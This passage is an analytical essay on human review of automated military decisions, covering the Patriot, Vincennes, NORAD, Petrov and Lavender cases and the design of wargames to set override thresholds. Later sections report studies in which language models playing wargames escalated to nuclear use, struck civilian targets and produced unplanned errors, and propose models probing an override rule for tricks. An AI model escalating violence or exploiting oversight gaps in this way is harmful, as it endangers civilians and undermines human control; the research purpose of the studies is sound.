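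Later writers often treat the shootdowns as a classic example of automation bias. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* reports that in 2004 the Army's chief of air defence artillery asked researchers to look into crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Those phrases describe the concern behind the review, so they are not by themselves evidence of its findings. CSET adds that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the mistake.

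The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was doing what the Army had taught it, so any excessive trust in the machine was shared by the people who wrote the training. The American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented the malfunction, which it traces to a disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. The British inquiry partly supports both views, because it lists the programmed criteria as well as training and firing doctrine among the contributing factors. Warning operators about automation bias would have addressed only a small part of that list.

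The Army had already tried a stricter rule in the 1991 war against Iraq. When the air campaign began, Patriot's computers controlled its responses and soldiers had no part in decisions to fire, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Batteries began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack in that theatre. Patriot units later switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. Yet CSET found that Army guidance in 2002 again made automatic engagement the default.

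After 2003, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also expected future wars to be more difficult for Patriot, which would have to handle missiles and aircraft at the same time. That is another reason to have separate settings for ordinary conditions and mass attacks, and to say who may switch between them.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and missiles. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's military also used.

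CSET says bias against automation did harm in this case. In its account, Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of this. The ship's data tapes show a steady climb to 13,500 feet and a transponder code of the type that civilian aircraft use, but military aircraft can send such codes too. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

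The crew therefore had no machine identification of the aircraft as an airliner to reject. They had labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing orders in the Gulf required that label for every aircraft coming from Iran. An operator later tagged it as an F-14, an American-built fighter that Iran flew.

The F-14 label came from a misread signal. The ship's identification supervisor queried transponders with a separate device, which received replies from one patch of sky and did not follow the aircraft. The supervisor left it pointing near the airport for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground probably answered with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the civilian timetable but found no flight listed, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the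 two airports were in different time zones.

This part of the case looks more like a commission error than a rejection of the machine. The supervisor attributed a real electronic signal to the wrong aircraft. The device's design made that mistake easy, which fits *Machine Failing*'s emphasis on software and procurement choices. The investigators wanted the Navy to find out whether the query could follow the selected track automatically.

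In the last half-minute, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, though his console should have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking his own console. He later told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything" to him because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Captain William Rogers was watching the gunboats on his own display, and the ship's large screens did not show altitude.

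The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied only on the system's information. So the crew did neglect correct data, but this would be algorithm aversion only if they saw the altitude and discounted it. Nobody can check whether they did, since investigators could not recover the actions that Rogers and his closest advisers took at their consoles. The evidence fits misplaced trust in colleagues better than distrust of a computer.

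The team had not all agreed. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. On the nearby frigate USS Sides, two sailors thought the aircraft was a regular civilian flight and said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. The group had the information it needed and did not use it, as in the War College game, where a planner defended a bad plan because the machine had approved it.

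The time available depends on where one starts the clock:

- About 7 minutes passed between the ship's first detection and the decision to fire.
- About 3 minutes 40 seconds passed after Rogers first heard of a possible threat.
- Less than a minute remained for the final decision, in the judgment of General George Crist, who headed US Central Command.

An exercise that gave Rogers seven minutes alone with this problem would have been far too easy.

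Rogers had told his superiors that he intended to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about 10 miles away because the Vincennes had detected no fighter radar. During that extra time, false reports arrived that the aircraft was descending. A longer wait would probably have corrected the Tornado's mistaken label, but more review time helps only if better information reaches the person deciding.

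Under the crew's rules, silence also counted as evidence of hostility. The Navy had told ships in the Gulf that they need not wait to be shot at before firing, and it had warned airlines that an aircraft which ignored radio calls might be at risk. The airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency, and the ship's radio warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft was being called. A person still had to authorise the missile, but in effect the default was to fire unless the aircraft answered or turned away.

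Recent experience made the threat more believable. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two commercial ones. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf area, but crews rarely had to challenge one. A sailor could reasonably have learned that challenged aircraft were almost never airliners, which was no help in recognizing the airliner that was shot down.

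Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal", according to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that one report would have been decisive, because an aircraft at either altitude could have attacked. If he was right, a better altitude display might not have saved the airliner.

Fogarty and Crist both supported more realistic training. Fogarty suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises should fly like airliners, transmitting civilian codes, close to simulated attackers. Crist wanted battle simulations to measure how overload and stress affect the players. The Vincennes had deployed early and missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed, although Fogarty judged its training adequate.

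### Two false warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Duty officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and within about six minutes the command had judged the warning false. In the meantime, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

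These precautions left the decision about nuclear weapons open while officers checked. A frigate can gain time in a similar way by turning away or launching decoys during a review. In a nuclear crisis such steps are also risky, because the other side may mistake aircraft taking off for preparations to attack.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a tense moment, as Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* describes. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet forces were on alert for retaliation. Just after midnight, a satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the warnings as a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds.

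In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. A real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not picked anything up. The lack of radar detection was weak evidence at first, since missiles from America would not yet have come over the radars' horizon. Petrov also said that he had never been certain. He did not control any nuclear weapons, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

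Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both interpreted a signal according to what they expected an attack to look like. The airliner seemed to fit the crew's expectations, while a warning of five missiles did not fit Petrov's. His reasoning was sensible, but it would have failed against an enemy who opened with a small strike. Looking for evidence that the same fault could not have produced is therefore a better rule than trusting one's judgment over the machine. It also agrees with Amoroso and colleagues' argument that people would have to verify every early-warning alarm.

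| Case | Time to decide | What the equipment showed | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | An anti-radiation missile and no friendly reply | Very little, because the battery had poor communications |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 1 minute at the end | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and a stray military code | The altitude on nearby consoles, which key advisers did not check |
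| NORAD, 1979 | About 6 minutes | A large missile attack | Satellites and radars that had detected nothing |
| Petrov, 1983 | A few minutes | Five missiles | Radars that had detected nothing so far |

The people who avoided disaster had both more time and better evidence, so four cases cannot separate the effects of the two. The table suggests that an override rule might specify not only a number of seconds but also that the reviewer must have a source of information independent of the system under review.

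### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for review time in a recent war comes from +972 Magazine, which in April 2024 published the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was reportedly whether the person was a man, since the armed groups had no women. The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the military knew it was wrong in about one case in ten.

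If this is accurate, the content of the check mattered more than its length. Checking that a target is male can reveal that the software has confused a man with a woman, but not that a man is a civilian. The chance of catching the second error would be close to zero whether the check took 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

Few of those names can have required a decision within seconds, so the short check was also a choice. One person could check 37,000 names in roughly five weeks at 20 seconds each, and about 31 people could spend ten minutes on each name and finish in the same time.

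The Israeli military disputes the account. It said in 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. American press reports later that year described a debate among Israeli commanders over whether people were sufficiently involved, which suggests that practice varied and was not settled.

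Some of the disagreement may arise because people mean different checks. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025) uses the reported Israeli systems as an example and divides such targeting into stages. Lawyers and commanders decide what sort of person may be attacked, somebody classifies an individual as belonging to that group, and somebody identifies and locates that individual before a strike. The 20-second check appears to belong to the classification stage. A longer check could have followed at a later stage, but carefully checking someone's location does not correct a mistake about whether that person is a fighter.

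Both sides could also be telling the truth as they see it, because the official statements describe what analysts are supposed to do, while the officers describe what they say happened. The experiment in which Israeli personnel trusted an AI less than human analysts doesn't settle the dispute, because those participants had no commander demanding more targets. Records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers refused could settle much of the dispute, but the Israeli military has not published them.

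### The war with Iran

There is less public evidence about human review in the 2026 war with Iran. Shereshevsky cites reports that AI decision-support systems played a central role in American and Israeli operations. They could have played that role under very different rules for review. The software might only have sorted intelligence for analysts who then spent hours on each target, or it might have sent ranked lists to officers who approved them in seconds.

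The pace of the strikes cannot show which of these happened. A force can attack many sites in the first days of a war because staff spent years preparing the target list, because it has many aircraft, or because software found new targets quickly. Even if AI did save time, it may have done so before the human decision, by matching images or drafting paperwork. To measure AI's contribution, researchers would need the date each target entered the list and the times when people opened and approved it. Neither government has published such data, or the number of recommendations that officers refused.

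An inquiry into a mistaken strike would need the same records. Suppose a database still lists a building as a barracks after it has become a school. An AI system that proposes the building as a target and an analyst who checks it against the same database will both be wrong. The inquiry could fairly blame the old data, the software that did not flag its age, or the rule that let one database count as confirmation. Calling the strike either an AI error or a human error would hide the differences between these faults.

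The same caution applies to air defence in the region. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* links the mistaken downing of a jet in 2026, which killed nobody, to the dangers of AI. A veteran who had served in Kuwait told the magazine he was puzzled by how it could have happened. The incident resembles the Patriot cases, but it is not evidence of automation bias unless investigators establish what the crew's equipment showed and whether someone relied on it too much.

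### When every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI could make war more destructive even if every reviewer were unbiased and every target they approved were lawful.

Their argument starts from the law of armed conflict, which forbids some attacks and permits others but never requires an army to attack. Armies leave many lawful targets alone, whether for moral or practical reasons or because they lack the staff to find and process more. Software that produces targets quickly removes the staffing limit, so what an army can do moves closer to the most that the law allows.

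Even perfect review of each strike would not stop total civilian deaths from rising with the number of strikes. If software let an army go from 100 lawful strikes a year to 2,000, and each was expected to kill two civilians, the expected toll would rise from 200 to 4,000 a year (these figures are invented). A perfect reviewer would still approve every proportionate strike, because the usual legal test weighs the expected civilian harm from each attack against that attack's military advantage.

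Shereshevsky says that this is a theoretical argument, not an empirical finding. It is also unclear how much a shortage of targets limits destruction, because an army may run out of aircraft or bombs first. Shereshevsky leaves open the possibility that an army hostile enough to its enemy would find other ways to cause as much damage without AI. A faster campaign might also end a war sooner and spare people who would have died in a longer one.

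The argument does not depend on AI being inaccurate. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force*, Shany and Shereshevsky accept that future autonomous weapons might be able to comply with the law. Better compliance would answer many of the usual objections to such weapons, but not this one.

One remedy they discuss is a stricter proportionality test for strikes that rely on decision-support software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed numerical limit, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that states would struggle to agree on what counts as high value. A fixed limit might encourage defenders to place their forces among civilians. Commanders might also avoid the stricter test by going back to human methods, even where the software distinguished fighters from civilians more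 accurately.

The argument supports an override rule with the kind of trigger raised in the Australian case study, based on totals instead of single decisions. After a set number of strikes, or a set level of expected civilian harm, a more senior commander would have to decide whether to continue the campaign, which is a separate question from whether the next target is lawful.

### What the records leave out

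Governments investigate disasters much more thoroughly than successful overrides. A crew that doubts a label, waits ten seconds and sees it change may never report the incident. Petrov's decision became public only years later, and his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep a proper log that night.

This makes it impossible to calculate how often people catch errors. In 2003, Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft that their equipment had misidentified. They caught 90 per cent of the errors if they also refused 18 wrong recommendations, but none if they refused no others. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war, but its public summary does not include the number of those observations that produced a false label.

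Secrecy removes more of the evidence. The board's full report is classified, and the published Vincennes investigation leaves out names and whole passages. Ten months after Nathan White's death, *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) described the Army investigation as still secret. Even close allies have trouble sharing evidence. The *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Select Committee on Public Accounts says the Tornado inquiry took 12 months, partly because Britain had difficulty getting American technical data in a format its own systems could use. Two countries that plan to share an override rule would need to settle how to exchange such data before an accident.

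The governments concerned also have a stake in the findings. The officers who reviewed the Vincennes case served in the same armed forces as the ship's crew, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs assigned the main responsibility to Iran. This is a reason to separate the conclusions about blame from the timeline, which rests largely on recorded data.

Where there are no recordings, investigators depend on memory, which can be badly wrong even in honest witnesses. Several members of the Vincennes crew remembered the aircraft being at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. The tapes show it was at nearly 13,000 feet and climbing. It passed through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

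## Designing a wargame that can set a threshold

The public record doesn't show how many wrong labels Patriot crews refused in 2003. The organisers of an exercise can count such refusals because they plant the errors themselves. They can therefore measure the two rates that the decision model needs, which are how often players catch errors and how often they refuse good advice. Measuring those rates requires a much narrower design than a typical crisis game.

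### One rule in four versions

The design starts with a single override rule. For the frigate, the rule might be that the watch officer must approve every shot at an object the software marks hostile. The trigger, the decision-maker and the information on the screen stay the same for everyone. The organisers vary the review time (10 or 30 seconds) and the default when it expires (hold or proceed), which gives four versions.

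At sea, a short review time usually means that the radar detected the object late, so the officer also has less of its track to study. In the test, every officer should see the same length of track, and only the deadline should vary. Otherwise the organisers couldn't tell whether officers made more mistakes because they had less time or because they saw less of the track.

The organisers then assign whole teams, rather than individuals, to the four versions by lot, because people on the same watch influence one another. They should draw lots separately within each navy and level of experience, so that one version doesn't get most of the veterans. Each team should work with only one default. A crew that has spent an hour with software that fires unless stopped will have learned to answer quickly, and would probably take that habit into a session where the software holds fire unless told to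 shoot.

### Planting the errors

Next, the organisers decide what share of the "hostile" labels will be wrong, say 3 in 100, and place those errors at random. Some sessions will then contain no wrong labels, as some real watches do.

Officers need a fair chance of catching most of the planted errors. For example, the screen might show that an airliner marked hostile is climbing steadily along a published route. A few errors should be impossible to catch from the screen, because real software makes those too, but the answer key has to list them separately. If officers miss only these, the navy should look at its sensors and displays, since more review time would not help. Planted errors also need believable confidence ratings, because an unusually low rating would alert officers to the error. The organisers can copy these ratings from the software's real mistakes in earlier tests.

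The rule covers only objects that the software marks, so the organisers also have to plant missed alerts, which are missiles that appear on the raw radar picture but that the software never marks. The review clock doesn't start for these missiles and no default applies, so the organisers can record only whether anybody reported the missile before it came too close. They should also count the harmless objects that officers reported as threats, because an officer could catch every missile by reporting every object.

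The software should occasionally give no label, leaving the officer to classify the object alone. Without these cases, the organisers can't distinguish an officer who copied the software's mistake from one who would have made the same mistake unaided.

### Counting refusals and silences

For every recommendation, the log needs the time it appeared, the time the officer first opened the details, the answer, the time of the answer, and whether the recommendation was right. Silence needs its own entry, because its effect depends on the default:

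| What the officer did | Recommendation was right | Recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Threat engaged | Wrongful shot |
| Refused | Threat missed | Error caught |
| No answer, default hold | Threat missed | Wrongful shot avoided, but nobody caught the error |
| No answer, default proceed | Threat engaged without review | Wrongful shot |

If the organisers counted only shots, an officer asleep at a console that holds by default would appear to have caught every error.

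Suppose, with invented figures, that officers with 10 seconds refuse 30 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones, and leave 20 per cent of each unanswered. If the default is to proceed, unanswered recommendations go ahead, so the ship avoids 30 per cent of the wrongful shots and loses 10 per cent of the good ones. If the default is to hold, it avoids 50 per cent and loses 30 per cent. Suppose also that a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad as a missed threat (F = 10M) and that delay spoils 1 per cent of the remaining good shots. Review is then better than firing unreviewed when the error rate is above 3.5 per cent with the proceed default, or above 5.8 per cent with the hold default. Switching from proceed to hold raises the threshold by more than half, even though the officers behave identically. In practice, officers may behave differently under each default,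 so the test has to include both.

### From counts to a threshold

Suppose officers in one version of the wargame catch 110 of 183 planted errors, or 60 per cent. If those decisions are independent, the true rate is probably between 53 and 67 per cent. With the other values from the 20-second example in the decision model, the threshold is between 2.1 and 2.7 per cent, which is precise enough to write into an order.

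However, no game can measure F or M, and their ratio can move the threshold far more than this sampling error does. The organisers should get the government's ratio in writing before they see any results, or somebody will be tempted to pick one that produces a convenient threshold.

### How many decisions the test needs

The aircraft-identification experiments offer a plausible size for the effect. Civilians followed wrong AI advice an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time and West Point cadets 8.3 per cent. Suppose that cutting the review time makes as much difference as that. The organisers want a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80 per cent power), and accept a one-in-twenty chance of seeing one that doesn't (the 5 per cent level). A standard formula gives the number of wrong-advice decisions required in each arm, meaning each of the two groups they compare:

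n = [1.96·√(2·r̄·(1 − r̄)) + 0.84·√(r₁·(1 − r₁) + r₂·(1 − r₂))]² ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ is 0.182, r₂ is 0.083 and r̄ is their average, which gives about 183 independent decisions per arm. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 12 per cent against 8.3 per cent, would take over 1,000 per arm.

Only decisions about wrong advice count towards the 183. If each team meets two planted errors, the organisers need about 92 teams per arm. With five people per team, they would need 920 people to compare two review times.

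Decisions within a team are rarely independent, so the correction for players who share a room applies here too, with k as the number of planted errors per team and ρ as the likeness of the team's decisions:

teams per arm = 183 × [1 + (k − 1)·ρ] ÷ k

| Planted errors per team | Teams per arm if decisions are independent | Teams per arm if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 110 |
| 5 | 37 | 66 |
| 10 | 19 | 52 |
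| 20 | 10 | 44 |

Each additional planted error helps less than the one before. At ρ = 0.2, the organisers would need 37 teams per arm even if each team met a thousand errors.

A wargame can test both the default and the review time without doubling the number of teams. If 184 teams are spread evenly over the four versions, 92 play with each review time and 92 with each default, so every team's result counts in both comparisons. But a navy may also want to know whether the default matters more when time is short. Detecting that interaction takes about four times as many teams if it is as large as the main effect.

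### Many short tasks and a few full games

Few navies could run 184 full wargames, but they can estimate the rates with short tasks and use a few full games to look for failures that nobody thought to test for.

A short task might put an officer and a radar operator at the ship's real console for half an hour. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, which included identifying ten aircraft. Each cadet received wrong AI advice about 1.1 times on average in the easier rounds, so 165 cadets would supply 183 decisions made with wrong advice.

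That experiment could be small because half of the advice was wrong. With 3 errors in 100, the organisers need about 6,100 recommendations per arm to get 183 wrong ones. At 20 seconds each, reviewing them takes 34 hours. If each pair handles 100 recommendations, it will see three errors on average, and 86 pairs per arm would be enough at ρ = 0.2. A large navy could manage this over a few months of ordinary training.

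The organisers run the full games after the short tasks have produced a candidate rule. A whole staff plays against live opponents who know the default and want to exploit it. Ten games have an 89 per cent chance of exposing a failure that occurs in one game out of five, but only a 40 per cent chance of exposing one that occurs in one out of twenty. In a typical failure, the enemy might send cheap decoys until the officer stops answering, or two allied ships might each expect the other to refuse. The organisers can then build that situation into the short tasks and measure how often it causes a mistake.

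A single game can change minds without any statistics. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. For research on AI in nuclear crises, Rautenbach favours experimental wargames with simple rules, one varying factor (such as whether players have AI advice) and dozens or even hundreds more playthroughs than usual. Such games could show whether AI advice changes how a crisis goes, but they would be an inefficient way to count missed errors.

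Splitting the work also eases what *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) calls the wargamer's trilemma. Designers want a game that resembles the real world, holds players' attention and produces data they can analyse, but each aim makes the others harder to achieve. For example, each extra option for players increases the number of games needed for a statistically significant result. Scripting the opponent makes games comparable but mutes the consequences of players' actions. In Island Intercept, a cyber wargame covered in the paper, players representing the United States and China competed directly, and the designers used the results to build a separate survey experiment.

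### How a game distorts behaviour

People who volunteer for a study of human control over AI will expect the AI to make mistakes. They will probably check its advice harder than a crew that has stood dozens of quiet watches, so they will catch more errors but also refuse more good advice. To make participants less suspicious, the organisers can present the session as a test of a new watch routine and give the officers other work to do. Afterwards, they should ask each participant whether and when they suspected planted errors, and check whether those who were suspicious refused more correct recommendations. The organisers must also eventually tell participants the truth, so all the teams from one ship should take part on the same day, before they can hear about the deception from each other.

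Frequent errors make officers more watchful than they would be with a reliable system. If the budget allows only a high error rate, the organisers could test a smaller group at the realistic rate and check how much the results differ.

Casualties in a game have no real consequences. Reddie and colleagues argue that consequences matter to players only as far as they care about the outcome, and that bored players may choose at random. Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, writing in War on the Rocks, add that games give players a strong bias towards action. An officer in a game may therefore fire just because holding fire is boring.

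The scoring can make this worse. If a missile hit ends the game for the whole team while destroying an airliner loses it a few points, players will shoot at doubtful objects, which is the right choice under those rules. A score sheet implies a ratio of F to M, so it should match the ratio the government chose. To make wrongful shots matter more to players, the organisers could have each team explain them to a serving admiral. If they do this for only half the teams, they can see whether it changes how teams play.

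The map can also affect how players behave. In SIGNAL, a nuclear wargame that Reddie and colleagues worked on, players treated a large unlabelled country at the top of the board as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. Naval officers who see a narrow gulf with an airport on the far shore may well think of the Vincennes and become unusually careful about airliners. Running the game with several different coastlines would show whether this happens.

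Finally, a wargame can affect real systems. In 1979, exercise data in a live warning system produced a false alarm of a Soviet attack. Organisers should run the test on a separate network and mark every simulated track so that live systems recognise and reject it. If a developer later trains the next version of the software on the exercise logs, planted airliners labelled "hostile" could enter its training data as real examples. The logs should therefore include the answer key or be kept out of the training data.

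### Language models as stand-ins for people

Finding hundreds of officers is the hardest part of this plan. Language models are cheap and always available, and League and Dawson point out that the models can play hundreds of games in hours, while human players would need months to play dozens. But it is unclear whether a model's decisions can replace an officer's.

In the closest comparison, from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave the Taiwan crisis that 48 human teams had played to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, a single model wrote the discussion of a six-person team and then chose the team's actions. They ran 80 games for each set-up and compared how often people and models picked each of 21 actions. They found no significant difference for 16 of the actions with GPT-3.5, 10 with GPT-4 and 9 with GPT-4o.

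This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because with 48 human teams a gap of 20 percentage points on any one action could easily go undetected. The least capable model also matched people most often, which would be odd if the matches came from a better understanding of how officials think.

The simulated discussions are a more serious problem for research on override. The simulated officials made short statements and rarely disagreed, a "farcical harmony" that persisted when the researchers instructed them to argue. Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the team's choices. A test of override needs people who object and people who ignore them, as happened aboard the Vincennes. Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to hold better discussions. The models of late 2026 may well do so, but researchers would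 have to compare them with human teams again.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with no human players. One language model at a time controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five models showed some form of escalation that was hard to predict. They often entered arms races and, in rare cases, launched nuclear strikes. Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results. Because people didn't play the same game for comparison, the experiment can't show whether they would have escalated less.

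### Payne's nuclear games

The best-known recent games attracted headlines about AI models using nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement.

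Payne reports that 95 per cent of the games reached tactical nuclear use. That may slightly overstate nuclear use, because the count includes every option at or above that level on the scale, and two of the higher options are threats to destroy cities. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to the positions held before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

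In Payne's wargames, opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included announcements that a country was considering nuclear weapons. But Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* reported this as the rate after an enemy used nuclear weapons. For actions at or above the level of tactical use, Payne gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent in an appendix, where the count is 4 out of 28. Payne doesn't explain the difference, but 5 out of 28 would be 18 per cent, so a single case may account for it. With so few cases, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 4 to 33 per cent. "De-escalated" also meant only that the other side did something less violent on its next turn.

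GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of the open-ended games and in all of those with a deadline. Payne's deadlines were a number of turns, between 12 and 20, after which the side holding more territory won. They did not limit how long a model could think, so the games did not test the effect of review time. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the story.

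The rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead won the game. One briefing told players that success required "decisive nuclear action". Under these rules, a person who wanted to win might also have learned to escalate.

### Off-ramps until told to win

League and Dawson's own games bear on this suspicion. In the first version, both sides' AI players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely, and they went no further than nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two again found a way out, this time without demonstrations. The games led to nuclear strikes only after one side received orders to settle a border dispute on its terms.

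League and Dawson conclude that the escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. Panda and Reddie attribute it to the training texts, which contain far more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or live with defeat. Both could be true, since a model might need an instruction to win before it draws on what it has read about coercion. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in two ways: they left goals open and allowed free-form moves. They propose running one fixed model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the move format separately.

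Running more games would not make a model behave more like an officer. Every copy of the same model has the same biases, so a thousand games would measure those biases precisely without removing them. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the situation on the board. A model on the frigate's watch might similarly refuse to fire at a climbing aircraft because its training data includes accounts of Flight 655, and that refusal would be weak evidence of what a tired lieutenant would do.

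Switching models can also change the answer. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with three models and found that Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per game, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. If organisers replaced their officers with a model, their choice of model would partly determine the result.

### An AI opponent for human players

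A model may be more useful as the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute held in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, with a naval escort.

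The AI combined military, legal, economic and media pressure over several turns. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage. This split the allies. Some wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument. They had 30 minutes per turn to reach a majority. If they failed, the alliance defaulted to hold and took no action, although each country could still act alone.

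Experts on Russia who reviewed the game found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or a gesture out of anger. The organisers had built a penalty for escalation into its instructions, just as Payne had built a reward into the rules, and in both cases the models behaved accordingly. The reviewers judged only whether the moves were plausible. Nobody played the same crisis against human experts acting as Russia, so the game can't show whether an AI or a human opponent is more realistic.

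The AI also made mistakes that nobody had planned. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on the 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas that Poland doesn't buy. A gamemaster was checking the AI's moves for obvious errors and let both through. In a test of override, unplanned errors like these would leave the organisers unsure how many errors the players had seen. A person should therefore check any AI-written material against the answer key before it reaches the players.

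With that safeguard, models could do much of the work that supports the human players. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write scenarios, prepare answers to questions that players might ask, help umpires judge unusual moves and search transcripts for moments when people's stated reasons didn't match their decisions. Models could also look for weaknesses in a draft override rule before any officer sees it. The organisers would give a model the rule, including its default, and run several hundred games in which it tries to get missiles through or trick the ship into shooting down an airliner. The model's biases matter less here, because a trick that works against the written rule is useful to know about regardless of who found it. Officers would then face the most effective tricks in the short tasks, and their refusals would provide the data for setting the threshold.
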